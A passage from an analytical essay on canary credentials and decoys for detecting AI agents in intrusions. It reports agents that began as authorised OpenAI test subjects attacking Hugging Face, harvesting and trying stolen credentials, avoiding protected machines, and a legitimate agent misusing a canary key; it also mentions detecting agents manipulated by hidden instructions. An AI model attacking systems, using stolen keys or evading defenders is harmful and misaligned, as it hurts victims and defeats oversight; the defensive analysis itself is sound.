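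It also isn't obvious what to count as one attacker. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the credentials that one agent posted on their shared message board had been canaries, other agents could have set off hundreds of alerts by trying them, or one agent's warning could have stopped the others from trying them. Because the agents shared information, they can't be treated as 700 independent tests.

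Records from the attacker's side would help, because they include decoys that an agent saw and ignored. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand complete transcripts. Sophos, a security company, notes that Anthropic contacted the victims after finding intrusions in its models' transcripts. Investigators could combine such transcripts with the victims' lists of decoys to calculate how often agents trigger the decoys they see. They would seldom have an equally complete record of what a human intruder saw.

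### Real agents do try the credentials they find

The FBI's December notice lists "use of newly discovered credentials" among the common signs of an attack by agents. Its earlier ARTEX report gives examples. Attackers used leaked credentials and administrator passwords left in website code, and ARTEX automatically tested what stolen cloud credentials allowed it to do. Some of the tests were dry runs, but a dry run still sends a request with the stolen key, so it should set off a canary key.

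Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a similar attack in which agents searched code repositories for secrets, broke into a store of administrator secrets and used stolen keys to run AI models. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another case, from Google, in which agents helped attackers plan, build and carry out a mass collection of credentials in under six hours.

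These accounts support the idea that agents readily use the credentials they find. But they don't include the number of credentials the agents found but didn't use, and human intruders use stolen passwords too.

Agents in real attacks sometimes take the defender into account. The FBI says that ARTEX users looked for Windows machines without a particular security product, and Trent says that the agents in CrowdStrike's case deliberately avoided protected machines. Avoiding protected machines isn't the same as avoiding decoys, however.

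There are few recorded contacts between real attacking agents and decoys. Besides Palisade's eight suspected agents, Pasquini and colleagues report that a small deployment of their decoys recorded real attacks, including one by an agent they identified as DeepSeek-V4.1. The news aggregator daily.dev summarises another case, in which a suspected agent made 58 requests to a decoy website in 19 minutes and extracted fake credentials from it. In each case the decoy stood alone on the internet, so the results don't show whether an agent inside a company would choose a decoy over a real target.

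Cox's account of the Hugging Face attack lists 11 stages, six at OpenAI and five at Hugging Face, where Tracebit's decoys could have raised an alert. This is a vendor's argument about what would have happened, and it assumes that the agents would have found each decoy and acted on it. Hugging Face's own report mentions separating "decoy activity" from genuine impact, but the phrase probably refers to distracting actions by the attackers, not to contact with planted decoys.

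The timeline shows how much warning a canary could have given. According to noze, the agents were using harvested credentials inside Hugging Face on 12 July. If one of those credentials had been a canary and the agents had tried it that day, the alert would have come 14 to 38 hours before the last recorded action, with at least 1,130 of the attack's roughly 17,600 actions still to come.

### When a company's own agent takes the bait

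Ghifiardi's fourth study shows that the assumption behind decoys, that only intruders touch them, may not hold when some legitimate users are agents. He ran four exercises, each with a group of attackers and one legitimate agent assigned to fetch records.

| Exercise | What controlled the agents | Attackers blocked | What happened to the legitimate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A fixed script | 4 of 7 | Fetched the records normally |
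| B | A model with 4 billion parameters | 4 of 5 | Used the canary key and lost access |
| C | A model with 9.7 billion parameters | 0 of 5 | Ran out of time |
| D | A model with 9.7 billion parameters | 3 of 5 | Saw the canary key but didn't use it |

In Exercise B, a very small model tried to use the canary credential instead of its own valid key, so one of the five clients that the gateway blocked was innocent. Defenders usually regard trying to use a canary credential as much stronger evidence of an intrusion than reading a decoy, which can happen by accident.

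Even a low rate of such mistakes could produce far more false alarms than real alerts. Suppose a company's approved agents run 1,000 sessions a day, and one session in 1,000 uses a canary credential. That would produce 365 false alarms a year. If the company also had two real break-ins a year and each set off one alert, only 2 of the 367 alerts, or about 0.5%, would be real. If approved agents made the mistake in one session in 100,000, there would be about four false alarms a year, and roughly a third of alerts would be real.

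In this example, the defender gains far more from reducing mistakes by approved agents than from raising the trigger rate among attackers, which is already 100%. Changing one rate without affecting the other may be difficult. An attacker and a company may use the same model, and bait that attracts one agent may attract the other. An approved agent that can't finish a task with its own key has much the same reason as an attacker to try a different one.

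False alarms also make automatic blocking more disruptive. A person could often recognise a mistake by an approved agent, but might take longer than 8 minutes. Ghifiardi's compromise is to treat the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence, and to keep the response limited and easy to reverse. His gateway blocked only the client that had used the canary, and only for 15 minutes. In the example above, approved agents would lose about 91 hours of access a year to the 365 false alarms, spread across 365,000 sessions. A company might accept that for an agent that summarises documents, but not for one that runs a payment system.

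Exempting approved agents from alerts would avoid the interruptions, but an intruder who took control of one could then use canaries unnoticed. An alert from an approved agent may also reveal a real problem. Cox suggests using canary credentials to detect when someone has manipulated a company's own agents with hidden instructions, and Tracebit says Google DeepMind has proposed honeypots for detecting misaligned agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had begun as authorised test subjects at OpenAI. If they had tried a canary there, OpenAI's staff might have taken the alert for a harmless mistake by one of their own agents.
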